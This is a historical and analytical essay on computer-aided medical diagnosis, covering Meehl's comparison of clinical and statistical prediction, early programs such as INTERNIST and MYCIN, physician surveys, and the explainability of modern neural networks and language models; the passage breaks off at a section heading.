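Vladimir Zworykin, a television engineer, turned to medicine in the 1950s after retiring from research at RCA. According to Hagley, the Delaware museum and library that holds his papers, he was responding to the rising cost of health care and a shortage of medical staff. He brought together engineers, statisticians and physicians to write diagnostic programs, mainly for blood diseases. The first demonstration took place in 1957 at RCA's laboratories in Camden, New Jersey.

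By 1964 Zworykin was arguing that a computer could extend a doctor's memory. In a speech quoted in Greene and Lea's *Digital Futures Past* (2019), he said that hospital records and journals held far more than any one person could remember, and that abstracts and indexes did not bring this knowledge to the doctor in a form she could use. A computer, he argued, could store and search it all. The argument still had appeal twenty years later, when *Will Computers Dehumanize Medical Care* (1984) cited University of Pittsburgh studies in which dealing properly with a patient whose complaint might still be almost anything could take at least 300,000 pieces of information.

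These premises are hard to dispute, but a doctor who cannot remember everything needs a good library, not necessarily a computer that reaches conclusions. Someone also has to collect the information. When Zworykin's team searched the medical literature for data, they found that researchers and clinicians had each reported cases according to their own preferences and biases. Experts also often disagreed about the correct diagnosis, so the builders could not easily tell when the computer was right. Yerushalmy had faced the same problem with the chest films.

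Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987) argued in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* that an imperfect memory aid can still be useful. Their example was the knowledge base of INTERNIST, a large program for internal medicine. The knowledge base gave a number for how often each finding occurs in a disease, where a textbook would say "frequently" or "uncommonly". The program's lists of diseases were usually too long to narrow the diagnosis much, but a doctor could use one to check that she had overlooked nothing.

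The shortage of doctors is a reason to hand over more than the recall of facts to programs. Advocates hoped that programs would do the monotonous parts of diagnosis and leave doctors more time to talk to their patients. Where doctors are scarce, the alternative to a program may be a long wait or no doctor at all, so even a mediocre program can be an improvement.

Doctors were not convinced that computers would save them any time. *Andrew Lea's "Digitizing Diagnosis"* (Lea, 2023), an extract from his history of the subject, quotes Stephen Yarnall and Richard Kronmal's complaint in 1966 that many systems made more work for the physician, with no immediate gain for him or the patient. Better machines could reduce the typing, but the saving also depends on how much of the program's work the doctor repeats. If she needs 20 minutes to examine a patient and 15 to check a program's assessment properly,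 she saves only a quarter of her time, and to save the rest, she would have to stop checking. So anyone who wants programs to relieve a shortage of doctors is also arguing, perhaps without meaning to, against having a doctor inspect every conclusion.

### Meehl's comparison

A shortage of doctors does not imply that a formula judges better than they do. Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, examined whether an experienced clinician who weighs the facts about a person in her head predicts better than a clerk who puts the same facts into a formula. His book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* grew out of lectures he gave in 1947 and appeared in 1954, after he had struggled to find a publisher, according to *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025).

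Some of his colleagues denied that the formula was a legitimate competitor. The psychologist Gordon Allport had argued in 1942 that if 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that this particular delinquent has an 80 percent chance of doing so, because causes in his own life determine whether he will. Doctors made the same objection to the British epidemiologist Bradford Hill, telling him that every patient is unique. He replied in 1952 that if this were so, clinical experience would be as useless as statistics, because a doctor also chooses a treatment by recalling what happened to earlier patients, sometimes only two or three of them. Hill's argument is stronger because nobody in a clinic has complete knowledge of the causes, though Allport may be right that such knowledge would give certainty.

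Meehl distinguished mechanical from clinical methods by how they combine facts, whatever kind of facts those are. A mechanical method is any fixed procedure that a clerk or a computer can follow, and it is actuarial if it relies on the rates of past outcomes. The clinical method is whatever the clinician does informally in her head. Even an impression from an interview can go into a formula once the interviewer has written it down as a rating.

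The earliest comparison Meehl found was about parole. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts, such as age and type of offence, about each of a large group of men paroled from three Illinois prisons, and counted how many were in each man's favour. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a collection of long extracts from the book, compares the count with the predictions of two prison psychiatrists. When the psychiatrists predicted success they were right 85 and 80 percent of the time, and the count was right 76 percent of the time. When they predicted failure they were right 30 and 51 percent of the time, against 69 percent for the count. The psychiatrists could set doubtful cases aside, while the count covered everyone. Recht gives the count 86 percent for success and 51 percent for failure, using a cut-off of ten favourable facts, so the size of its lead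 depends on the cut-off.

In a 1943 study by Theodore Sarbin, counselors at Minnesota predicted the first-term grades of 162 new students using test scores, a long questionnaire and an interview with each student. A clerk predicted the same grades from two numbers, each student's high school rank and an aptitude score. For women, the correlation with actual grades was 0.69 for the counselors' predictions and 0.70 for the clerk's. For men, it was 0.35 for the counselors' and 0.45 for the clerk's.

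*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes a comparison closer to medicine. In 1941 Wittman studied how 343 patients with schizophrenia responded to electroshock. The psychiatric staff predicted each result at a conference, and a scale predicted it by adding up 30 ratings. The scale was right for about 81 percent of the patients and the staff for about 45 percent. Several of the ratings were vague psychiatric judgements, so the psychiatrists had helped to supply the evidence behind the scale's more accurate predictions.

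Meehl counted between 16 and 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly they were selected, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better. Grove and Meehl later reclassified the exception as a tie because of a statistical error. In 1954 Meehl was more cautious than his reputation suggests. Nearly all the studies dealt with predicting reoffending, success in training, or recovery from a serious mental illness, and some had tested a formula on the same people whose data were used to set its weights. He also knew little about how good the clinicians were, and left open whether a few exceptional ones could consistently beat the formula.

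By 1996 Grove and his colleagues had collected 136 studies comparing clinicians with formulas, including some on medical diagnosis, prognosis and choice of treatment. They excluded any study in which only the clinicians could skip the hard cases. In most studies the clinicians had more information than the formula, and they never had less. The team counted a study as a win only if the gap in accuracy was at least about as large as the gap between 60 and 50 percent correct.

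| Result | Studies |
|---|---|
| Formula clearly better | 64 |
| About equal | 64 |
| Clinicians clearly better | 8 |

The eight comparisons that clinicians won had nothing obvious in common, and medical doctors were no more common in them than in the rest. Experience and years of training made little difference. Recht summarizes a separate 2006 analysis of 48 comparisons, in which statistics did better in 52 percent and clinicians in 10 percent.

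Grove and Meehl would count the 64 ties between clinician and formula in the formula's favour, because it is usually cheaper. Someone who also wants a person to answer for the decision could just as reasonably count them in the clinician's favour, since keeping her in charge in those studies would not have noticeably reduced accuracy.

### Why the formula wins, and the broken leg

Much of the formula's advantage comes from consistency. Suppose 100 patients have identical recorded findings and 70 of them have the disease. A formula that predicts disease for all of them is right 70 times. A doctor who tries to pick out the 30 healthy patients, but cannot tell them apart from the sick ones, might diagnose the disease in 70 patients and rule it out in 30. On average she will be right about 49 of the sick patients and 9 of the healthy ones, a total of 58.

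Recht puts this in general form. Let *q* be the share of patients in such a group who have the disease, *p* the probability the forecaster states, and S(*p*, *y*) the penalty for stating *p* when the outcome is *y* (1 for disease, 0 for none). The average penalty in the group is then

*q* × S(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*) × S(*p*, 0).

The best *p* therefore depends only on *q* and the scoring rule. If the penalty is the square of the error, the average penalty is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *p* = *q*. With *q* at 0.7, a doctor who says 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.21, and one who says 0.9 has 0.25. Recht concludes that Meehl's contest was rigged, because once everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average score, the best method must be statistical.

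His proof shows that the best possible rule is statistical, but not that any particular formula will beat any particular doctor. A real formula has to estimate *q* from past patients, and if those patients were few or came from a different kind of clinic, a good doctor may do better. The 136 studies therefore add evidence about how real formulas perform, which the proof can't provide.

The doctor can also do better than the formula if she knows something that distinguishes patients it treats alike. Meehl's example was a Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays but has a broken leg this Friday. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, so the clinician is right to ignore its prediction.

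Meehl accepted all this. But many other facts seem as decisive as a broken leg. Suppose that Glotz goes to the cinema on 45 of 50 Fridays. Someone who always predicts that he will go is right 45 times. A clinician who makes an exception for the two Fridays when his leg is in plaster is right 47 times. Suppose she also predicts that he'll stay at home on ten Fridays when he looks tired, and he goes anyway on nine. She is now right only 39 times, fewer than if she had made no exceptions at all.

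Meehl proposed checking how often a clinician had been right in the past when she said that a case was different. If she had done worse than the formula in such cases, her colleagues should ignore her. On this view, as he wrote in the book's last paragraph, "always the actuary will have the final word".

### What is left of the veto

Under Meehl's rule, clinicians could lose their veto because the right to override depends on results. Suppose a program answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 800 right. A doctor overrides it 100 times and is right in 40 of those cases. The program was right in the other 60, so together they get 780 right, 20 fewer than the program alone. She can still describe 40 patients for whom she corrected the program's mistake.

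Melton tested roughly this arrangement in a study Meehl reviewed, asking 14 counselors to predict the grades of 543 students. Counselors who saw the formula's prediction before making their own tended to be less accurate than the formula alone, though the difference was only of borderline significance. The weaker counselors, however, predicted as well as the good ones when they could use the formula. The counselors were graduate students forecasting grades, so the study is weak evidence about physicians, but it does show that we cannot assume two judges are better than one.

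Many clinicians replied that they used both methods and saw no conflict. Grove and Meehl thought this reply sounded plausible but avoided the issue. When the formula and the doctor disagree about whether to operate or wait, the doctor can't do both, so someone has to decide in advance whether the formula or the doctor's judgement will prevail.

Meehl's result doesn't affect the other parts of accountability. A doctor who may not override a formula can still check it for outdated base rates and demand that its makers fix them. According to Recht, Meehl also thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions, and claimed superiority for statistics only where there was a short list of possible answers. A differential diagnosis often starts as an open-ended question, because the doctor has to think of the right disease before choosing among four or five.

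Clinicians are also good observers. In another study that Meehl describes, skilled case readers rated specific factors from interview notes, and a crude index of those ratings correlated 0.52 with the clients' later progress in a fresh sample. When the same readers predicted progress directly from the same notes, they did no better than chance, so they could see what mattered but could not combine it into a prediction. If doctors are like these readers, medicine needs them most at the start of a diagnosis, to examine the patient, but they exercise the veto at the end, when someone has to combine the findings.

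### Reasons for holding back

Critics of the computer stressed that it depends on what people enter. Medical World News wrote in 1967 that a computer relies on its programmers for judgement, and repeated a description of it as "an idiot machine" that makes errors as fast as it produces correct answers. A follower of Meehl could answer that a doctor who has misjudged a swelling will also reason from the wrong finding. That is true if the findings are fixed, as they were in Meehl's studies, but in a clinic a doctor who gets an odd answer can go back and feel the swelling again. This is a good reason to keep a doctor at the bedside who can revise what is entered, but not a reason for her to overrule the calculation when the findings are right.

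A harder problem arises when patients enter the data themselves. In the waiting room, patients filled out the Cornell Medical Index, a questionnaire with 195 yes-or-no questions. Cummings reports in *Don't Mind Me* that problems with translation and cultural differences made the answers to such questionnaires much less uniform and informative than doctors in other countries had hoped. Applying a formula consistently doesn't solve this, because any error in how it interprets an answer will recur for every patient who understands the question in the same way.

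Other critics argued that some clinical judgements resist formal statement. In *Clinical Judgment* (1967), Alvan Feinstein, a Yale physician who had trained in mathematics, argued that the name of a disease leaves out much of what a doctor uses to choose a treatment, such as the order and severity of the symptoms. Although people often associate him with these critics, he was more hopeful and wanted clinicians to define such observations properly. *Medical Applications of Computers* (1984) goes further, holding that much of what happens between doctor and patient has no precise objective description, and that computers can make the physician more effective "only under the physician's direction".

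Robert Taylor of IBM had already replied to this kind of argument. He saw no more reason to make a machine work like a brain than to build a car with legs. Meehl's formulas support him, since they predicted well without imitating anyone's reasoning. Taylor's reply addresses doubts about accuracy, but a doctor finds it easier to check reasoning that resembles her own. If the program reaches its conclusion by a very different route, she may be unable to say where it went wrong. Greene and Lea write that the prospect of such opaque diagnosis deeply unsettled many people at the time.

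Responsibility is another reason to limit how much judgement doctors hand over. Nobody can discipline a machine or take away its licence, so the doctor must answer to the patient and is therefore entitled to check the machine's work. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits argued in 1987 that a program, like any human consultant, has to justify its conclusions to the physician responsible for the patient.

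Meehl thought that responsibility was instead a reason to defer to the more accurate method. In 1986 he wrote that a professional who uses a less accurate method because it feels warmer, and charges ten times as much for it, is not behaving ethically. On that view, the doctor also has to answer for overriding a correct program. The two positions are compatible if she can examine the program and has a record of how her overrides turned out, but few early systems could have provided either.

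In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that computers ought not to perform some tasks even if they could, because those tasks require one person to understand and respect another. Greater accuracy would not answer this objection. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions, and he was alarmed that some psychiatrists saw it as the beginning of automated therapy.

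Weizenbaum's argument is strong for psychotherapy, or for deciding whether to prolong a dying patient's life, but much weaker for counting blood cells, and most diagnosis lies in between. Meehl had met a similar feeling among psychologists, who thought it "spiritually disreputable" to forecast a person's behaviour with an equation, and he had little sympathy for it. A fairer test would be to ask the patient, who may prefer a machine's more accurate diagnosis and want a person to explain it.

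The last worry was that doctors who stop practising a skill will lose it. This is a problem for anyone who wants doctors to keep a veto over the program, because doctors can override it well only if they could have made the diagnosis themselves, and the program takes away the cases on which they would have practised. Those who want to drop the veto have a good reply, which defenders of the veto cannot use, that doctors have given up other skills without harm once an instrument did the job better. Researchers have since tried to measure the loss of skill.

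### What the builders told their colleagues

The builders of early programs had to sell them to doctors who held many of these views. Keeve Brodman, a psychiatrist at Cornell, began with the Cornell Medical Index, a questionnaire, and went on to the Medical Data Screen, a program that used patients' answers to suggest diagnoses. In *Digitizing Diagnosis*, a review of Lea's book, Moreira (2024) traces the questionnaire back to a wartime test that the military used to identify gay men. The test's purpose was openly prejudiced, but neither patients nor their doctors could have guessed this origin from the printed form used in the clinic.

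Doctors could accept the questionnaire as a modest aid. The British Medical Journal wrote in 1952 that it gave the hospital doctor almost as much information about a patient's complaints and personality as a good family doctor would have, and that it could fill gaps in a referral letter. Brodman grew more ambitious, and by 1959 he believed that the correct interpretation of symptoms could be so logical and completely defined that a machine could do it. His group tested their system on nearly 6,000 outpatients. Their 1966 paper in the Journal of the American Medical Association still had a cautious title, "Computer-aided diagnostic screening for 100 common diseases". That year an anonymous reviewer of a manuscript about the program wrote that only "ignorants, Luddites, and denialists" would deny that computers would soon make better value judgements than the average physician. In 1972 the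 drug company Roche decided not to market the Medical Data Screen.

HEME, the blood-disease program of Ralph Engle's group at Cornell, grew out of the punched cards and the 1961 computer study by Lipkin, Engle and their colleagues. Its early supporters had high expectations. At IBM's first medical symposium, in 1959, the hematologist B. J. Davis reported that a computer had sorted raw patient data into clusters that largely matched the diseases in textbooks. He and his colleagues imagined machines that would revise their own tables of disease as new data came in, perhaps more accurately than physicians could. By 1969 the Cornell team had conceded that they could promise at most a program that matched the existing textbooks, in a branch of medicine that is relatively easy to lay out as a logical tree.

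Most builders worried that doctors would reject the computer. Zworykin complained in 1960 of the misconception that his group wanted to replace the doctor with a "cold, hard, calculating machine". Engle shared this concern but worried more about doctors who were too willing to let a computer decide. A printed answer did not show the uncertain choices that he and his colleagues had made in writing the program, and he feared that doctors would find its "aura of finality and correctness" hard to resist. He told them to treat the output as one piece of evidence among several and to learn how the program worked. He also disliked phrases such as "thinking machines", because people might take them literally.

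Lea points out that the builders had to assure doctors that the computer did not threaten them, even though the whole case for building it was that doctors' memory and judgement were not good enough. This is a reason to read the builders' reassurances with some scepticism. Engle's warning is more credible than most because he was asking his customers to trust his own product less.

### From replacement to partnership

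In *Medicine and the Computer* (1970), William Schwartz, a physician at Tufts University, predicted that computing would have its main effects by "augmenting and, in some cases, largely replacing the intellectual functions of the physician". He also warned of psychological, organizational, legal and economic problems, and thought that policy-makers would have to plan for them. Years later, Szolovits and Pauker's *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited* described the article as a "clarion call" to augment human reasoning, a description that omitted Schwartz's prediction of replacement.

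Schwartz had expected the computer to transform medicine by the year 2000. Halfway to that date, he and his co-authors found few if any programs in active use as consultants to physicians. Programs that matched findings against stored descriptions could not handle a disease that changed over time, one illness that altered the signs of another, or the effects of earlier treatment. Programs made of if-then rules were used outside medicine, for example to diagnose faults on telephone lines, where a missed fault is easier to tolerate than a missed diagnosis in a seriously ill patient.

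The three authors saw more immediate promise in reversing the roles, so that the doctor reached her own conclusion and the program looked for mistakes. A program can criticize a physician's plan far more easily than it can devise one. This arrangement keeps the doctor in practice and lets her form an opinion before she sees the machine's, but it saves her no time and does nothing about the shortage of doctors.

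Randolph Miller and Fred Masarie, who had worked on INTERNIST, came to think that its builders had chosen the wrong relationship between doctor and program. In what they called the "Greek oracle" model, the doctor brings a case to the program, supplies the requested facts, and waits for a diagnosis. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (1990), they partly blamed this ambitious model for the failure of diagnostic programs to spread. They redesigned INTERNIST as Quick Medical Reference, and according to *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine*, they wanted it to be much more interactive and to leave the user in control.

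Engle reached a similar conclusion in 1992, looking back on thirty years of work. He advised his successors to stop trying to make computers act like diagnosticians and to concentrate on getting relevant information to physicians while they made their decisions. Zworykin had wanted something similar from an electronic memory in 1964.

The case for partnership rested partly on principle and partly on the failure of the attempt to replace doctors. The difference matters, because the argument that doctors must stay in charge because programs cannot follow a disease over time loses its force once a program can. Even in 1990 the retreat from replacement was less complete than these papers suggest. Miller (1994), in *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, agreed that no single diagnostic system was in widespread use, but added that simple ones had become common. Greene and Lea give the example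 of the electrocardiograph that prints its own interpretation. Doctors had grown so used to it that they no longer thought of it as computer diagnosis.

### Letting the program decide some cases alone

Many of the technical obstacles that Schwartz and his co-authors listed in 1987 are now much smaller. Programs read images directly, and language models can take in a patient's whole record, so far more of medicine comes in the machine-readable form that Meehl's comparison requires. Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol argued in the journal Radiology in 2025 that doctors and programs should divide the work, and that doctors should no longer check every output. In one of their arrangements, the program handles some cases by itself and radiologists take the rest. American regulators set a precedent in 2018, when they permitted a program that screens for diabetic eye disease to give its result without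 a clinician reading the image.

The case for such a division rests on the shortage of doctors and Melton's finding that a second judge can make things worse. Suppose a program reads 10,000 chest films and clears the 4,000 it rates most clearly normal, but eight of those 4,000 people do have tuberculosis. If the radiologist from the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 70 percent and a specificity of 98 percent, rereads all 4,000 films, he will find five or six of the eight cases and recall about 80 healthy people. The patients as a group may do better if he instead spends that time on the 6,000 doubtful films, where most of the disease is.

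The philosophers Bishop and Trout contend that experts would sometimes do better to hand their caseload to a formula that a clever eight-year-old could work out, and then accept the child's decision. But past predictions on this subject give reason for caution. Moreira recalls that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that medical schools should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Seven years later, programs could beat radiologists at specific tasks, but few people thought medicine could do without new radiologists.

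Recht accepts Meehl's evidence but objects to letting statistical rules make the final decision. Recht argues that these rules become less accurate as the population changes, and that medical risk scores may stay the same for decades although they stop working well within a few years. Doctors who defer to their apps also lose expertise. In Recht's view, doctors can weigh benefits that the scores leave out, and the effect on an individual patient matters more to that patient than the average effect.

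The point about averages is the weakest of these. A patient who knows of nothing that sets her apart from the others has good reason to want the method with the best average. The point becomes much stronger if she has the equivalent of a broken leg, such as recent travel to a place where an unusual infection is common, and nobody involved can notice it. A service could reduce the risk by asking every patient a few such questions and sending anyone who answers yes to a doctor, but that covers only the exceptions someone has thought of in advance.

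Staleness is the more serious objection, because it is hard to detect in cases that no doctor sees. Meehl wanted clinicians to record how often their predictions were right, and a program that works alone needs the same check. In the example above, radiologists could reread a random 5 percent of the films that the program clears. That is 200 films for every 10,000 people screened, with an average of 0.4 missed cases among them. The service would have to screen about 25,000 people to expect one missed case in the sample, and the radiologist would overlook it three times in ten. The program could get considerably worse before anyone noticed, unless the service reread many more films and gave up part of the time it had saved.

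## Surveys of doctors, and programs built to explain themselves

Meehl and his critics argued over how much judgement doctors ought to hand to a formula, but few people had asked doctors what they wanted. The surveys of the 1960s and 1970s mostly covered computing in general. Teach and Shortliffe, in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (1981), asked 146 physicians about consultation programs, which take in the facts of a case and give advice. Shortliffe had a stake in the answer because he had written MYCIN, a program for choosing antibiotics, in the 1970s, and he and his colleagues at Stanford University had put years of work into getting it to explain itself.

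### What doctors asked for

Of the 146 physicians, 85 had registered for a Stanford course on medical computing and filled out the questionnaire before the course began. The other 61 were the 41 percent who replied from a random sample of 149 Stanford faculty members and affiliated local doctors. The questionnaire covered eight possible uses of computers, 17 effects that consultation programs might have on medicine, and 15 things a program should be able to do. The doctors rated each of these 15 from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

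| A consultation program should … | Average rating |
|---|---|
| explain its decisions to the doctor | 1.42 |
| be portable and available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

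Doctors rated explanation highest of the 15 statements. But the ratings don't quite support Teach and Shortliffe's conclusion that doctors would reject a program that gave dogmatic advice, even if it was impressively accurate. Both statements about accuracy were demands for perfection, and a doctor who doesn't insist on perfection may still care a great deal whether a program is right 95 or 80 percent of the time. No doctor had to choose between an accurate program that could not explain itself and a less accurate one that could.

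The doctors did not expect consultation programs to reduce the need for specialists, and they were more willing to accept programs that helped with their work than programs that took over part of it. They thought it slightly more likely than not that patients would blame the program for mistakes. Surgeons accepted an average of 4.35 of the eight uses, compared with 6.03 for doctors in medical fields such as pediatrics and family practice, but the groups of doctors hardly differed on the 15 demands.

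That agreement is some reassurance about a sample drawn from around one medical school. Teach and Shortliffe acknowledged in a footnote that they could not generalize with certainty to the whole country, which is a safer position than the one in their recommendations, where they saw no reason to expect a national survey to come out very differently. Half of the course participants answered the questionnaire again after the course, and their average demand had risen from 0.44 to 0.72, with the order unchanged. All 15 teachers were researchers building such programs, so the participants may have absorbed some of the teachers' priorities.

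A much larger survey, the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), collected answers from 1,692 American physicians in January and February. Among those who answered the question, 72 percent used at least one AI application in their practice. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39 percent, while 17 percent used AI to assist with diagnosis.

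The doctors rated 21 factors that might help them adopt an AI tool. The two they most often rated important were validation of its safety and efficacy by a trusted body, with monitoring over time (88 percent), and data privacy (86 percent). They also wanted a channel for reporting problems and coverage under their ordinary malpractice insurance. Of seven regulatory actions, 31 percent ranked first a clear framework for who is liable when a tool is wrong.

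These surveys can't show whether doctors' priorities have shifted from explanation to validation, because neither is known to have covered both. Teach and Shortliffe's 15 demands did not include outside validation, and the American Medical Association's published results include no question about whether a program should explain its advice.

Rating scales also make it easy to call everything important, and a majority of the 2026 respondents rated 19 of the 21 factors that way. A ranking, such as the one for regulatory actions, is more informative because doctors must put some items above others. But even a ranking shows only what doctors believe would win their trust. A hospital could learn more about explanations by recording how often its doctors open them, and even more by testing whether reading them helps doctors spot a program's mistakes.

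### Working backward from the organism

MYCIN advised doctors on blood infections and meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. The doctor answered its questions at a terminal, and the program identified organisms that might be responsible and recommended drugs. Its knowledge base consisted of if-then rules that its builders obtained from experts. Under rule 9, if an organism is round and Gram-negative (it does not keep the violet dye in a standard laboratory stain), there is strong evidence, rated 0.8, that it belongs to the genus *Neisseria*.

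MYCIN began with a goal and searched backward for the facts it needed. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, traces one such search. To identify an organism, MYCIN tried the rules whose conclusions could name one. Rule 9 failed if the organism was a rod. Rule 3 could help only if the organism's category of bacteria was known, so finding the category became a new goal. Rule 37 could determine the category of a Gram-negative rod that can live with or without oxygen, if the patient had not caught the infection in hospital. No rule could establish where the patient had caught it, so MYCIN asked the doctor.

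If the doctor typed WHY instead of answering a question, MYCIN printed rule 37. It listed the three conditions already established and the one still needed, with a note that the answer would help determine the organism's category. A second WHY moved up a level to rule 3, which concerned the organism's identity. HOW moved back down to show the basis for a finding. For the finding that the organism could live with or without oxygen, MYCIN cited rule 27. For the Gram stain result, it printed "You said so" and the number of the question she had answered.

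The builders could provide this because they had written every rule from about 60 standard components, each with its own English template. As it ran, the program recorded every goal, the rules it tried for that goal, and why any of them failed. WHY and HOW drew on that record, so MYCIN could not cite a rule it had not used.

Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* gives an example of what a doctor could do with such a trace. In answer to a question from MYCIN, the doctor says that a patient named Smith is not a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. One rule then marks Smith as definitely not immunosuppressed, and a second uses that result to mark him as definitely not having received corticosteroids, drugs that weaken the immune system. A third rule, which points to *E. coli* and two other organisms in patients on these drugs, therefore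 never applies.

Suppose Smith does take corticosteroids, but at a dose the doctor did not think worth mentioning. After the consultation, she can ask whether MYCIN considered steroids. It replies that it had already concluded he was not receiving any, names the rule it used, and refers her to question 23. She can then see that her answer caused the error and that the rule drew too strong a conclusion from it. She can correct the answer and tell the program's makers which rule to change.

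### Adding up the evidence

The 0.8 in rule 9 is a certainty factor. Shortliffe and his colleague Bruce Buchanan devised these numbers so that MYCIN could combine rules that each gave only partial support. If one rule supports an organism with a factor of 0.4 and another with 0.3, the result is

0.4 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.58.

The first rule removes 40 percent of the doubt, and the second removes 30 percent of the remaining 60 percent, for a total of 0.58. The order makes no difference, because 0.3 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.3) is also 0.58. Further rules that support the same conclusion bring the total closer to 1 but never past it.

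The method avoided the problem of the missing numbers because an expert had to supply only one figure for each conclusion of a rule, and no base rates. According to *The Certainty-Factor Model*, it became the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based programs.

One objection to these certainty factors is that they look like probabilities but aren't. MYCIN's builders first tried to treat them as probabilities and combine them by Bayes' formula, but gradually gave up that interpretation, according to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*. In the formal model of 1975, a factor measures how much the evidence changes the probability of a hypothesis, as a share of the prior doubt. Suppose new evidence raises the probability that one organism is the cause from 50 to 55 percent, and raises another's from 10 to 40 percent. The first gets a factor of 5/50, or 0.1, and the second gets 30/90, or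 0.33. The second therefore ranks higher by certainty factor, although the first is still more likely to be the cause.

The rule for combining factors can also give the wrong probability. If an organism has a base rate of 10 percent, then on the 1975 definition a finding with a factor of 0.4 raises its probability to 46 percent, and one with a factor of 0.3 raises it to 37 percent. The rule combines these into a factor of 0.58, which corresponds to 62 percent. But if the two findings are independent, both in patients with the organism and in patients without it, Bayes' formula gives 82 percent. With a base rate of 1 percent, the rule gives 58 percent and Bayes' formula gives 97 percent. If the two findings are really one fact counted twice, the rule's probability is too high instead of too low.

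In practice, experts supplied the factors by judgement, and Clancey found that those in MYCIN's causal rules generally mixed how likely a diagnosis was with how important it was to consider when choosing a treatment. An organism might get 0.4 because it was fairly common, or because missing it would be disastrous. Ledley and Lusted had kept probability and value separate. A doctor who disagreed with a MYCIN factor could see the number but could not tell whether she disagreed with the probability or the value.

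Shortliffe came to accept much of this criticism. *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, which he wrote with Heckerman, describes the theoretical and practical limits of the factors and recommends belief networks, which represent the links between diseases and findings with proper probabilities. MYCIN's advice had done well in a blinded evaluation despite the crude numbers. The greater danger was that a doctor inspecting the program's reasoning would take 0.58 to mean a 58 percent chance.

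### The reasons behind the rules

In the late 1970s William Clancey built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's knowledge base to teach medical students. He was surprised at how little MYCIN's explanations of its steps could help a student, since its rules came from experts and it had looked like ready-made teaching material.

One MYCIN rule says not to prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic, to a child under eight. A student who asked why the program asked for the child's age would see this rule, but the program could not explain the reason for it. Tetracycline binds to developing bones and teeth and can permanently blacken the teeth. Nobody had put this in the knowledge base because MYCIN could choose a drug without it.

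A doctor who knows the reason for a rule can also judge when to break it. If a child has a life-threatening infection that only tetracycline will treat, the doctor may well accept the stained teeth. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, an earlier version of Clancey's argument, makes the point that experts can depart from a rule in difficult cases because they can reason about its justification. A clinician who sees only the rule has little basis for deciding whether to follow it. Doctors wanted to be able to override the program, but MYCIN's trace left out the knowledge they needed to judge when to do so.

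Clancey also found that the rules hid the experts' strategy. A rule's author might list "the infection is meningitis" before "the infection is bacterial" because it makes sense to settle the broader question first. MYCIN followed this order but could not explain it. Sometimes the order was arbitrary. Whether MYCIN asked about alcoholism before steroids depended on how the rules were numbered, which reflected only the order in which someone had typed them in.

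The experts could not always supply the missing reasons either. When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken. Clancey later thought that a more accurate label for MYCIN's list of rules would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know". MYCIN's trace accurately showed what the program had done, but not how those doctors thought or why the rules were right.

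### When there are no rules to print

A neural network that reads chest X-rays multiplies and adds the image's brightness values through many layers of numerical settings, rather than following written rules. Its developers can print every setting, but nobody can read them as medical reasoning. Developers therefore use separate methods to estimate which parts of the input mattered most. LIME fits a simpler model to the network's behaviour around one case, while SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the input's features. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, point out that such methods show which features influenced a prediction most but not what the model has learned about them.

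If a program reports tuberculosis and highlights the upper right lung, the doctor knows where to look but not whether the network responded to a cavity, an old scar or a wire lying across the patient's chest. She may see a cavity there and assume that the network responded to it.

In *AI-Assisted Decision-making in Healthcare*, Lysaght, Lim and colleagues (2019) want diagnostic tools to be explainable, but compare them to an X-ray machine, which a doctor can use without understanding its engineering as long as she knows its performance and limitations. They suggest that published data on a tool's performance would help her understand how it weighs the evidence and decide when to override it. The comparison holds for deciding whether to use the tool at all, but is weaker for a single patient, because the program interprets the evidence itself, whereas an X-ray machine leaves that to the doctor.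 If she knows that the program's published sensitivity is 90 percent, she can expect it to miss some cases, but she can't tell whether it has missed this patient's.

A language model will explain any diagnosis in fluent medical prose, but this may not solve the problem, because "explanation" can mean several things. *The Right to Explanation in AI* (Noë, Bouhouita-Guermech and Zawati, 2025) found no consensus on the definition, even in countries that have written a right to explanation into law. It helps to distinguish three kinds of explanation a clinician might receive.

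- A true trace records the computation that produced the answer, as MYCIN's did.
- A plausible justification is a set of reasons that would support the answer, whether or not they had anything to do with producing it.
- Independently checkable evidence is something she can verify without trusting the program, such as a laboratory result or a shadow on the film.

A language model writes its reasons as it writes everything else, by producing likely text. It does not take them from a record of its own calculations, as MYCIN did. Its reasons may still match what led to the answer, in which case researchers call them faithful.

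### Removing the stated reasons

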